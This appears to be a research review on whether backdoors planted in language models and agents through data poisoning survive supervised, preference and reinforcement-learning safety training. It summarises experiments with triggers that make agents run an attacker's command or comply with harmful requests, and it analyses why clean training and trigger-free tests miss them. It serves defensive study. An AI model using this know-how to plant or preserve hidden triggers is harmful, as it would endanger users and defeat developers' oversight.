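Behaviours planted early in training can harm users only if they last until the model is finished. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) is the fullest test of whether they do. The researchers trained agents from scratch on poisoned web text, put them through the usual later training stages on clean data, and measured the backdoor after each stage.

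### An agent from pretraining to release

The agents had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Poisoned text made up 0.1% of their pretraining data and trained them to run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared.

The team next did supervised fine-tuning on clean data, using about 135,000 examples of command-line work and general instructions, along with 15,000 safe replies from conversations about harmful subjects. They then did preference training on about 9,400 pairs of answers that differed in safety. The final stage, which was unrelated to safety, used reinforcement learning to reward the agents for solving 200 command-line tasks.

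The table gives the attack success rates of the 4-billion-parameter agent in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

| Trigger and measure | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path, at least one success in 32 attempts | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 |
| File path, single attempt | 48.7 | 48.3 | 50.9 |
| Rare string, at least one success in 32 attempts | 13.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 |
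| Rare string, single attempt | 2.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The team's headline figures count an attack as successful if it works at least once in 32 attempts, because an agent in real use may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The single-attempt figures in the paper's appendix better indicate what happens when one user encounters the trigger once. In a single attempt, the file path worked about half the time and the rare string about one time in 55.

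Together, the two measures also show how the successes were distributed. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

$$P_k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

With p = 1.8% and k = 32, that comes to about 44%, but the measured figure was only 10.5%. The rare string therefore worked about 17% of the time on roughly 10% of the prompts and never worked on the rest. An attacker who failed with one task would do better to try a different task than to repeat the first.

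Neither safety stage made much difference to the file-path backdoor once it had appeared. There is no good measurement from before the supervised stage, so how much of the backdoor that stage removed is unknown. Straight after pretraining, the file path worked at least once on 30.2% of prompts on average, but the three runs ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%. The models had not yet learned the test's conversation format, and the backdoor appeared after clean fine-tuning taught it to them.

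The three runs also differed a good deal at the end of training. For the 4-billion-parameter agent, the final rate of at least one success ranged from 87.9% to 96.7% with the file path and from 3.8% to 20.0% with the rare string. For the 1.7-billion-parameter agent with the file path, it ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

#### Larger models kept more

The success rate rose with model size for both triggers, much more steeply for single attempts. In the finished agents, single attempts with the file path succeeded 0.7% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters, 10.9% at 1.7 billion and 50.9% at 4 billion. With the rare string, the rates were 0.1%, 0.4% and 1.8%.

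The team suspects that larger models better retain a rarely seen association through later training. However, most of the gap already existed after supervised fine-tuning, when the file path worked at least once on 14.2%, 55.9% and 92.0% of prompts in the three sizes. The larger models may instead have learned the backdoor better during pretraining.

#### Stating a rule and demonstrating it

All the figures so far come from poison that stated the rule that the trigger calls for the command. Poison that instead demonstrated the behaviour through sample conversations worked far less well. In the finished 4-billion-parameter agent, the file path succeeded at least once on 3.2% of prompts, and the rare string on 0.0%.

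The team tentatively suggests that training on clean conversations can overwrite a pattern of response without correcting something the model has learned as a fact. The difference is a problem for developers who mainly worry about poison that resembles the misbehaviour it causes.

The file-path backdoor also worked about equally well with paths that the model had never seen, as long as they contained the same company's name as the paths in the poison.

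#### Smaller amounts of poison

The team tested smaller amounts of poison in single runs, so those results are less certain. In one run, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 50,000 poisoned documents among 40 billion tokens. Reinforcement learning on ordinary command-line tasks weakened this model's backdoor more than preference training for safety did. The rare string triggered the backdoor at least once on 30.1% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 29.4% after preference training and 20.8% after reinforcement learning. The single-attempt rate fell from 5.2% to 2.2% during reinforcement learning.

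Although 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models produce gibberish, none of the five agents the team tested with that number ever ran the command. The models may never have learned the backdoor, or they may have lost it during the first clean stage.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the implanted behaviour. When given 300 command-line requests without a trigger, the poisoned agents never wrote the attacker's command at any stage after pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

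Two gaps in the experiment limit how far the result generalises. Many developers now add a stage of training on high-quality data between pretraining and fine-tuning, and the team did not test whether that would remove the implanted behaviour. The attacker's command was also the same text every time. A behaviour that has to adapt to the situation, such as inserting a different subtle flaw into each program, might be harder to preserve.

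### Training a model to refuse

The agents' safety data covered harmful conversations, but the planted behaviour was a command. Refusal training had a better chance of working in an experiment by Iwahana and colleagues (June 2026), because they planted compliance with harmful requests, which refusal training is meant to stop.

In one experiment, researchers planted a different backdoor in each of three copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The triggers were a meaningless word, Shakespearean style and a particular sentence structure. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy on harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals. The test used 99 harmful requests.

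| Trigger | Complied with the trigger, before | Complied with the trigger, after | Complied without the trigger, before | Complied without the trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless word | 83.84% | 57.58% | 5.05% | 3.03% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.93% | 87.88% | 2.02% | 1.01% |
| Sentence structure | 77.78% | 24.24% | 3.03% | 1.01% |

Refusal training removed more than two-thirds of the successes for the sentence structure, less than a third for the meaningless word and almost none for the style. The drop for the style was five requests out of 99, which could be chance.

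A developer who tested the models without the triggers would have been reassured. The model with the Shakespearean backdoor complied with two of the 99 plain requests before the training and one afterwards, and its general helpfulness score rose slightly, from 5.21 to 5.44 out of 10. But it still complied with 87 of the 99 requests when they were reworded in Shakespearean style.

These numbers come from one run on one model, and the keyword search for refusals may overstate the remaining danger. But the gap between 1% and 88% is far too large for such errors to explain. The experiment is good evidence that refusals can become nearly universal on ordinary requests while a backdoor stays almost intact.

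The team ran this training only as a baseline for their method, which removes unknown backdoors by planting a dummy backdoor and then removing it. They had no reason to make the baseline as strong as possible, and more varied refusals or a longer run might have worked better.

### Four behaviours planted during pretraining

The kind of behaviour also affects how much of it remains after safety training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted four behaviours in separate models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. The team then fine-tuned the models on helpful conversations and safe answers, and afterwards used the same datasets for preference training.

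A behaviour counted as persistent if it still had a measurable effect after safety training, compared with a model trained without poisoned data. It could therefore be much weaker than before and still count. For most of the behaviours, success could not be measured reliably before fine-tuning, so the results can't show how much of the effect safety training removed.

The simplest behaviour, producing gibberish after a trigger, persisted almost perfectly through safety training. Some models still produced gibberish for 100% of prompts containing the trigger, and without it their text was indistinguishable from that of clean models. The effect was still clear when only 0.001% of the training tokens were poisoned, and poisoning 0.01% worked about as well as poisoning 0.1%.

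Zhang and colleagues produced a lasting backdoor with sample conversations, the kind of poison that did so badly in the agent study. Sample conversations can therefore work when the behaviour is simple enough. Gibberish is simpler to implant than a command, which the agent must reproduce correctly to be useful to the attacker.

The second behaviour, repeating the user's prompt, also persisted. An attacker could use it to steal private instructions. In all but the smallest model, the trigger extracted more of the prompt than a handwritten attack extracted from clean models.

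The third was a bias with no trigger. The poison made models prefer one product to its competitor, or get a simple factual comparison wrong, and the finished models still favoured the attacker's choice on questions they had not trained on. A bias can meet Zhang and colleagues' standard for persistence even after becoming much weaker, as in the later experiments by Graf and colleagues.

The last behaviour was compliance with harmful requests, and the finished poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones. Zhang and colleagues found that the models could not reliably give coherent harmful answers even before safety training, so there was little for it to remove, although later work sometimes counts this as a backdoor that did not persist. The trigger still often made the finished models lapse into incoherent text.

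Larger models did not keep these behaviours more reliably, except for the repeated prompts. In the agent study, by contrast, model size mattered a great deal. Gibberish was already close to its maximum in some models, which left little room for it to increase with size.

### Behaviours that faded

Some backdoors fade when a model continues training on clean data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* includes several measurements of this, mostly in its appendices.

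In one, Souly and colleagues took a nearly finished copy of Pythia. They taught it to switch from English to German with five batches of poison, then completed its pretraining with about 1,000 batches of clean text. The attack success rate fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the amount of clean training. If t is the number of clean batches, the curve has the form

$$\text{ASR}(t) \approx a - b \ln t,$$

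where a and b are constants that depend on the run. Under such a curve, going from 10 clean batches to 100 removes as much of the backdoor as going from 100 to 1,000. The early losses are quick, but removing the rest takes more and more data. At the end of this run, the backdoor still worked some of the time.

The clean text also helped the attacker by making a tester less likely to set off the backdoor by accident. Just after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German even in response to phrases that resembled the trigger. Further training on clean text quickly stopped this, but it weakened the effect of the real trigger only slowly.

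How fast a backdoor faded during clean training depended on how the poison had been mixed into the training data. Souly and colleagues compared three mixtures that had all reached a success rate of nearly 100%. One rate fell faster than another at first but was the higher of the two after 3,000 batches. The success rate just after poisoning therefore doesn't reliably predict how long a backdoor will last. The team drew no conclusion about the cause of the differences because they had only three cases.

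#### Clean data after the poison

Fine-tuning removed the backdoor more completely. In the Llama runs where all the poisoned examples came first, training on 100,000 harmless examples afterwards brought the attack success rate close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen. None of the later examples contained a harmful request, so a backdoor that undermines safety can disappear without any safety training.

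When the team instead mixed the harmless examples with the poisoned ones, new poisoned examples kept renewing the behaviour throughout training. Clean data therefore gives a developer more protection when it comes after the poison than when it is mixed in.

A much smaller amount of clean data weakened a backdoor in a coding agent. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted the backdoor with 2,500 poisoned and 2,500 clean traces, then fine-tuned the agent on 5,000 clean traces of solved programming tasks. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 40% in a 7-billion-parameter model and to 49% in a 3-billion-parameter model. Much of the remaining backdoor behaviour survived subsequent reinforcement learning on clean tasks. The larger model never misbehaved on 100 matching test cases without the trigger.

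An attack that works 40% of the time is still serious in software that many people use. If the agent encounters the trigger on a thousand users' computers, it would harm about 400 of those users.

Preference training can also weaken a planted behaviour even when its data isn't about safety. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) studied models that had learned an attacker's behaviour from poisoned examples of step-by-step reasoning. The researchers trained one of these models, with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 samples of correct and incorrect mathematical reasoning. The attack success rate dropped but stayed above 50%, and the model got worse at ordinary benchmarks. The researchers suspect that the new samples conflicted with the reasoning style the model had learned, so training removed some useful ability along with the planted behaviour.

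#### Correcting the behaviour directly

Planted behaviours dropped most sharply when the later training directly opposed them. Souly and colleagues used answers in German to stand for harmful answers. They simulated safety training with a small dataset that paired German questions with English answers, much as refusal training pairs harmful requests with harmless replies.

The team gave this training to two copies of GPT-3.5-turbo that had learned to switch to German, one from 90 poisoned examples among 10,000 and the other from 180. Between 50 and 100 corrective examples weakened the backdoor substantially, and at least 100 brought its success rate below 30%, though not to zero. In Pythia, 2,000 corrective examples reduced the success rate almost to zero, whether or not the model had first trained on 52,000 ordinary instructions.

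These are the best results for the defender in any of the experiments, and they show that a backdoor can be fragile. However, a developer could write such a dataset only because the unwanted behaviour was known and easy to describe. A developer who feared an unknown backdoor would not think to teach a model to avoid German. The team also says it did not test whether backdoors survive realistic safety training.

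In the refusal experiment, training also opposed the planted behaviour, but the Shakespearean backdoor barely changed. This difference in results is hard to explain because the two experiments differed in model, trigger, behaviour and training data, and any of these could be responsible.

### Triggers designed to last

In most of these experiments, the researchers simply chose a trigger. An attacker who controls the whole model before publishing it can search for one that will last longer. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three small models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters.

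The poisoned models had been taught to refuse needlessly when asked to judge sentiment. The team first fine-tuned each model on clean examples of the same sentiment task, which is about the best choice for a defender who knows which task the attacker poisoned. They then trained it on mathematics and programming, mixing in some clean sentiment examples so that it would not forget the sentiment task. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent.

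| Model | Kind of trigger | After planting | After clean training on the same task | After mathematics and programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Ordinary | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Optimised to be easy to learn | 100 | 4 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Optimised to last | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Ordinary | 87 | 4 | 2 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Optimised to be easy to learn | 100 | 77 | 29 |
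| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Optimised to last | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Ordinary triggers almost disappeared from these two models. In the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, the ordinary trigger still worked 70% of the time after clean training on the same task. The smallest model kept the most triggered behaviour, which is the opposite of what the agent study would suggest. But the ordinary trigger had never worked more than 46% of the time in the largest model, so training had less to remove.

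The trigger that was easy to learn worked every time at first, but by the end it worked in fewer than a third of tests in every model, so early success does not guarantee that a trigger will last. The lasting trigger did better because Cui and colleagues had chosen it so that learning the clean task would change the weights in much the same direction as learning the backdoor.

A developer's efforts to preserve a model's useful abilities may also preserve a backdoor, as they did in this experiment. When the team left the sentiment examples out of the last stage for the largest model, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 67%, and accuracy on clean sentiment examples fell from 87.8% to 80.8%.

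The fine-tuning in this experiment was ordinary and included no safety training, so the result doesn't show whether the lasting trigger would survive training to refuse. An outsider who posts poisoned data on the web couldn't use the method as the team did, because it requires calculations on the model itself. The method is mainly a risk to people who download models from strangers.

The study of coding agents found a smaller advantage for a backdoor designed to last. After training on the 5,000 clean traces, this backdoor still worked 80% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter model and 74% in the smaller one, compared with 40% and 49% for the ordinary version. However, the attacker's clean training data shared 470 message sequences with the data the developer later used. The advantage might be smaller against a developer whose data the attacker had never seen.

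### How much remained

The table summarizes the main results. Success rates are for single attempts, except in the first two rows, which count at least one success in 32 attempts. Those rows also start from the supervised stage, because earlier measurements were unreliable.

| What the researchers implanted | What training followed | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a command, file-path trigger, 4-billion-parameter agent | Preference training for safety, then reinforcement learning | 92.0% | 92.7% |
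| The same command, rare-string trigger | The same | 13.1% | 10.5% |
| Complying with harmful requests, meaningless word | Refusal training | 83.84% | 57.58% |
| The same, Shakespearean style | Refusal training | 92.93% | 87.88% |
| The same, sentence structure | Refusal training | 77.78% | 24.24% |
| Gibberish, planted in pretraining | Supervised and preference training, including safety | Not measured | Up to 100% |
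| Complying with harmful requests, planted in pretraining | The same | Never properly learned | No measurable loss of safety |
| Harmful action by a 7-billion-parameter coding agent | 5,000 clean traces | 100% | 40% |
| Complying with harmful requests, poison at the start of fine-tuning | 100,000 harmless examples | High | Near zero |
| Switching to German, Pythia | 2,000 examples that correct the behaviour | High | Near zero |
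| Needless refusals, ordinary trigger, three small models | Clean training on the same task | 46%, 87% and 100% | 0%, 4% and 70% |
| Needless refusals, trigger designed to last, the same models | The same, then mathematics and programming | 100% | 99% to 100% |

Later training weakened most of these backdoors and almost removed several. The near-removals came after training on a large amount of clean data, on examples that opposed a known behaviour, or on clean data for the task the attacker had poisoned. General safety training had effects ranging from no visible change to a reduction of about two-thirds.

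Reinforcement learning that rewards correct work seems particularly ineffective against backdoors. It left the file-path backdoor as strong as before and much of the coding agents' backdoor in place. Syros and colleagues also saw hardly any change in their poisoned checkpoints. The main exception is the 1.7-billion-parameter agent with the rare-string trigger, whose single-attempt rate more than halved.

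Nobody has published a comparable test on a model as large as those that leading companies now release. Apart from GPT-3.5-turbo, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed, the largest model in these experiments had 8 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers test this by adding harmless backdoors to their large pretraining runs, at several poison rates, and checking which ones remain at the end.

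## Why training on ordinary prompts misses rare triggers

Training corrects the errors a model makes on its training prompts. If a trigger never appears in those prompts, the model never makes the error that needs correcting. The triggered behaviour then changes only if corrections on other prompts happen to affect it. This may be the main reason general safety training removed less of the triggered behaviour in experiments than training aimed at a known behaviour did.

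### Errors on sampled prompts

In supervised fine-tuning, the training program takes a batch of B prompts with their answers and changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = -\frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x_i, y_i;\theta),$$

where η is the learning rate and ℓ is the loss on one prompt and answer. The gradient ∇ℓ is the direction in which a change to the parameters would raise that loss fastest, so the program moves the opposite way. A prompt outside the batch adds nothing to the sum. A prompt in the batch adds little if the model already gives every token of the wanted answer a probability near 100%.

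A backdoor can escape correction because the training prompts lack the trigger and the model already answers them well. Before its refusal training, the Llama model with the Shakespearean trigger complied with only two of 99 plain harmful requests. The training therefore had few wrong answers to correct, although differences in wording between the model's answers and the training answers would still have changed the parameters somewhat.

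*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* includes a fairly direct test of this explanation. The researchers trained a poisoned 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 20 batches of 1,024 web texts. The backdoors remained as effective as before when none of the texts contained a trigger. But when 1% of the texts, about 200, contained one of the triggers followed by the text's normal continuation, that trigger largely stopped working. The test was short, however, and backdoors sometimes fade over longer training on clean data.

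Reinforcement learning can miss a backdoor even when the trigger does appear. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of G answers to each prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If all the answers get the same reward, none is above average and, as *DAPO* (2025) explains, the prompt has no effect on the model. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the probability of this when each answer is simply right or wrong:

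$$P(\text{no effect}) = q^G + (1-q)^G,$$

where q is the chance that an answer is right. Suppose that a backdoor works 98% of the time and the model writes eight answers. All eight will then be wrong about 85% of the time, and the training will do nothing about the backdoor. If the backdoor worked only half the time, the figure would be under 1%. The most reliable backdoors are therefore the hardest for this kind of training to correct.

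The method in *DAPO* replaces prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong, so that every prompt in a batch contributes to training. It would therefore usually discard the prompts that revealed a reliable backdoor. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves more generally that the expected gradient on a prompt is close to zero whenever the rewards for its answers barely vary, whether those rewards are high or low. Supervised examples avoid this problem because they supply the right answer.

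### How many behaviours never appear

Suppose that a model shows some behaviour on a share p of prompts, and that a developer draws n training prompts at random. Each prompt fails to show the behaviour with probability 1 − p, so the probability that none of them shows it is $(1-p)^n$. For K behaviours with shares $p_1, \dots, p_K$, the expected number that never appear is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} (1-p_i)^n.$$

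Biologists face the same problem when they estimate how many genetic variants a sample has missed. *Scaled Process Priors for Bayesian Nonparametric Estimation of the Unseen Genetic Variation* describes a version in which one individual can have several features, each with its own probability, just as one prompt could set off several behaviours.

Suppose a model has 100 unwanted behaviours. Ten of them each appear on one prompt in 1,000, 30 on one in 100,000 and 60 on one in a billion. The table gives the expected number that never appear during training.

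| Training prompts | Of the 10 with p = 1/1,000 | Of the 30 with p = 1/100,000 | Of the 60 with p = 1/1,000,000,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 29.7 | 60.0 | 93.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.0 | 27.1 | 60.0 | 87.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 60.0 | 71.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.1 | 22.1 |

After 100,000 prompts, about 71 of the behaviours have never appeared. After a million, about 60 still haven't. For comparison, safety training for the poisoned command-line agents used about 15,000 safe replies and 9,400 preference pairs.

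The average failure rate would make training look much more successful than it was. Before training, the 100 behaviours together affect about 1.03% of prompts. If training removed each behaviour the first time it appeared, 100,000 prompts would reduce that share to about 0.011%. The developer would see failures fall by 99%, although 71% of the behaviours would remain.

Ecologists can estimate the chance that the next animal they see will belong to a new species without knowing how common any species is. *On species richness and rarefaction* describes the Good–Turing estimate, which divides the number of species seen exactly once by the number of animals seen. In the example, about 11 behaviours would have appeared exactly once after 100,000 prompts, which correctly gives a 0.011% chance that the next prompt shows a new one. After a million prompts, most likely no behaviour would have appeared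 exactly once, so the estimate would be zero even though 60 behaviours had yet to appear.

Developers choose many training prompts to provoke bad behaviour, rather than sampling them at random from ordinary use. This makes the failures they have thought of appear more often but does little to expose a trigger they don't know about. Training on the same prompts several times gives the trigger no new chances to appear. If the trigger is a string that nobody would normally write, even a billion ordinary prompts will almost certainly not contain it.

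#### One appearance may not be enough

The table is optimistic in treating a behaviour as removed once it has appeared. If removal takes k appearances, the probability that the behaviour survives is the chance of fewer than k appearances in n prompts:

$$P(\text{survives}) = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j}.$$

In the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments, it took 50 to 100 corrective examples to substantially weaken a known behaviour. With k = 50, about 90 of the 100 behaviours in the example would survive, whether training used 100,000 prompts or a million. Even in a million prompts, a behaviour that appears on one prompt in 100,000 would appear only about ten times.

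#### What a clean test shows

The same formula limits what a developer can conclude from tests without failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A developer who sees no triggered behaviour in n randomly sampled prompts can be 95% confident that its rate on such prompts is below about 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no side effects in a trial does not show that a drug has none.

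The poisoned command-line agents never wrote the attacker's command in response to 300 requests without a trigger. By the rule of three, the failure rate on such requests was probably below 1%. The largest agent still wrote the command about half the time when requests contained the file-path trigger. To establish with the same confidence that the rate on ordinary prompts was below one in a billion, a developer would need about three billion tests without a failure. Even then, the developer would not know how often the agent fails on prompts chosen by someone who knew the trigger.

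Training is most likely to have removed the common failures, so the failures that remain are the ones least likely to show up in tests that use the same kinds of prompts as the training data.

### When corrections carry over

Training on one prompt usually changes a model's answers to others, or it would be of little use. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* gives a formula, due to Ren and Sutherland, for how one supervised training step on a prompt x with answer y changes the model's response to another prompt x′:

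$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, A(x')\, K(x', x)\, G(x, y).$$

π stands for the model's probabilities for the next token. G is the model's error on the training prompt, and K measures how far the responses to the two prompts depend on the same parameters in similar ways. A converts changes in the model's raw scores into changes in log-probability. If G or K is zero, the response to x′ stays the same. Training on ordinary prompts can therefore weaken a backdoor only while the model still makes errors on them and the parameters that would correct those errors also affect the response to the trigger.

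*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) gives a similar formula for reinforcement learning, which sums the effects of all the training prompts and weights each by its reward. One part of K compares the model's internal representations of the two texts. These representations were often similar even for unrelated texts, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in another, so most corrections probably have some effect on most prompts.

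However, Tomihari also showed that if the representations never point in opposing directions, this part of the effect boosts the tokens of the rewarded answer most, whatever the other prompt is. Rewarding refusals would therefore make the opening words of a refusal slightly more likely after any prompt, including one with a trigger. That might weaken an unreliable backdoor, but probably not one that the model follows with near certainty.

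In an experiment with handwritten digits, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found that K, which measures how strongly training on one input affects the output on another, stayed fairly stable during training. If language models behave similarly, the effect of training on ordinary prompts on the response to a trigger is largely fixed before safety training begins. More training on the same prompts would then bring smaller and smaller benefits as the model's errors on them disappeared.

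#### Evidence from image and speech models

An early version of the gradient argument concerned individual neurons. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) studied networks in which triggers activated neurons that were inactive on clean inputs. Neurons of the type they used get no updates while inactive, so fine-tuning on clean data should leave them unchanged. Consistent with this, fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate only from 99% to 92% in their traffic-sign classifier. But the rate fell from 77% to 44% in a speech classifier and from 100% to zero in a face classifier, so inactive neurons don't fully explain how fine-tuning affects triggered behaviour.

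The team then designed an attack that forced clean and triggered inputs to use the same neurons. Fine-tuning now worked much better than before on traffic signs, reducing the attack's success rate from 90% to 42%, but no better than before on speech, where the rate fell from 78% to 52%.

When clean inputs and the backdoor use the same neurons, training on clean data changes those neurons but doesn't necessarily remove the backdoor. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) retrained one of these networks with different settings. Clean inputs then also activated the backdoor neurons, and the defence that Liu and colleagues recommended, which removes inactive neurons before fine-tuning, failed.

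Training on clean data can leave a backdoor in place partly because many parameter settings perform equally well on that data, and some of them include the backdoor. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) found that image classifiers often stayed in such a "backdoor region" during fine-tuning, even with all the available clean data. Once a model does well on that data, further training tends to change its parameters little.

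By contrast, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* that enough clean training will erase a backdoor if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it has a single lowest point and curves upwards all around it. Large neural networks don't meet this condition, but backdoors also faded in the team's experiments with image classifiers. In these experiments, the team changed the clean data a little at each update, for example by rotating handwritten digits another four degrees. The changing data probably kept producing new errors, so the parameters kept moving. Higher learning rates made the backdoors fade faster.

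### How triggers work inside language models

Whether corrective training changes a backdoor in a language model depends partly on how much the backdoor relies on components the model also uses for ordinary prompts. The best evidence comes from the Gaperon models, which have triggers that make them switch languages. These backdoors seem to use their own components to recognise the trigger and shared components to produce the language.

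*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* used activation patching to look for the shared part. The researchers gave a model a text with a fake trigger, replaced the output of one attention head with its average output for the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They repeated this for every head, then did the same with ordinary French and German texts in place of the trigger.

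They compared the ten most important heads for each trigger with the ten most important for ordinary text in another language. The usual measure of overlap between two sets is the Jaccard index,

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

the number of items the sets share divided by the number in either. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the three model sizes, which means that three to six of the ten heads were the same. Chance would have given less than 0.01. Disabling the shared heads made German continuations much less likely, with or without the trigger, but had no clear effect on French in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that French is close to a default for models trained on so much of it.

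Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. In the early layers, about ten attention heads combined the trigger's nine tokens into a signal at the text's last position. The signal passed through the middle layers in a form different from the model's usual representation of French. Simple classifiers trained to recognise French from the model's internal activity labelled most of these layers English. In the last layer, a component that also handles ordinary French turned the signal into French words and accounted for about 62% of the trigger's effect.

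Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as perpendicular to the model's direction for French. But they also report that the model has no stable direction for French in many of those layers, so this description is less certain than the fact that the classifiers missed the signal.

The distinction between recognising a trigger and acting on it also appears in a model's internal features. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features identified the triggers almost perfectly, but switching them off rarely stopped the model from changing language. Switching off a selected group of other features reduced the rate of switching to French by up to 79 percentage points, and activating a single feature made the model write French on up to 95%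 of prompts without the trigger.

If other backdoors have the same structure, ordinary training has little chance of removing them. Clean prompts activate the part that produces French, but a developer can't train that part away without losing the model's French. The part that recognises the trigger has no useful function, but clean prompts don't activate it, so training on them is unlikely to change it much. Backdoors may also share parts with one another, and some attempts to remove unknown backdoors rely on this.

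The same reasoning may explain why models that had learned to switch to German were so easy to correct. The corrective examples discouraged German in general, which probably weakened the shared part, but a developer who did this would give up a useful ability. A backdoor for harmful requests might likewise depend on the model's general ability to give helpful answers.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* leaves open whether harmful backdoors also reuse existing parts of the model. Changing languages is harmless and easy to measure, and all three studies used models from one family.

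### Triggers that someone supplies

When an accidental fault has a trigger too rare to appear in training, it is often reasonable to treat the fault as too rare to matter. In a service that handles a billion requests a day, a behaviour with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring on each request would appear about once a day, and most such failures would do little harm.

The argument fails when an adversary can supply the trigger. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* placed the rare string in text that an agent might read, such as a support ticket, a chat message or a log. An attacker who can get text in front of an agent can use the trigger whenever they like, however rare it is otherwise. The planted command also downloaded a script from the attacker's website. The attacker could rewrite that script, and so decide what to do to the victim, long after the model's release.

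The file-path trigger doesn't even require this, because it occurs naturally on the targeted company's computers. Suppose the company sends one in every 100,000 of the requests a model receives, and half of the company's requests mention such a path. The trigger would then appear in only one request in 200,000 overall.

### Partial generalisation

A stronger objection is that safety training generalises. Models refuse many harmful requests unlike any in their training data, so they might also learn to refuse when a trigger is present. This happens to some extent, but in the refusal experiment by Iwahana and colleagues, safety training helped far more against some triggers than others.

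Refusals of prompts without the trigger are equally consistent with the rules "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests unless the trigger is present". These examples don't teach a clean model the exception, but they also don't contradict it in a poisoned model that has already learned it. Safety training can still weaken the exception through the parameters that prompts with and without the trigger share, but the effect will vary between backdoors, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure it.

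### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make the model misbehave and then train it to respond correctly to them. The chance that this search finds the trigger matters more than the trigger's share of ordinary prompts, and it can be much higher.

Blind guessing won't find many triggers, since a list of 50,000 words yields 125 trillion three-word sequences. A search can do far better if inputs close to the trigger have some effect, because it can keep the most promising guesses and improve on them. Some variations of the French trigger in Gaperon do have an effect. Kulumba and colleagues found that the trigger worked at least 96% of the time in five of the six possible word orders. When they scrambled its nine tokens, the model still favoured French on 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact trigger.

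A trigger that has no effect until every part is present would give a search much less information to guide it. But attackers may find such triggers hard to use, since triggers with many required parts have been much harder to implant.

Developers searching for triggers also have to recognise the failures that triggers cause. If they check only for harmful answers to harmful questions, they can miss a trigger that makes the model write subtly insecure code. They can search for a wider range of failures, but they need some way to measure each one.

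Another option is to search inside the model instead of among its inputs. *BAN* (2024) argues that ordinary fine-tuning fails to remove backdoors from image classifiers because clean data doesn't activate them. The method looks for small changes to a classifier's neurons that make it mislabel clean images, then trains it to label the images correctly despite those changes. The changes can activate the backdoor without the trigger. The method needs a correct label for every image, but a language model's task often has many acceptable answers, so a model that answers differently after such a change has not necessarily failed.

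## Looking for poisoned data and hidden triggers

A developer can look for a backdoor in the training data or in the finished model. The data is usually easier to search, because poisoned examples often contain both the trigger and the behaviour. But people who download a model rarely get its training data, and an insider may have deleted the poisoned examples after training.

### Filtering and records of origin

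A filter gives each training example a score and removes the ones that look suspicious. Some filters are classifiers that recognise harmful content. Perplexity filters flag tokens that are unusually hard to predict, such as a string of random characters in an ordinary sentence. Other methods run the examples through a model and flag any small group that produces unusual internal activity. Each kind of filter depends on an assumption about how poison differs from clean data.

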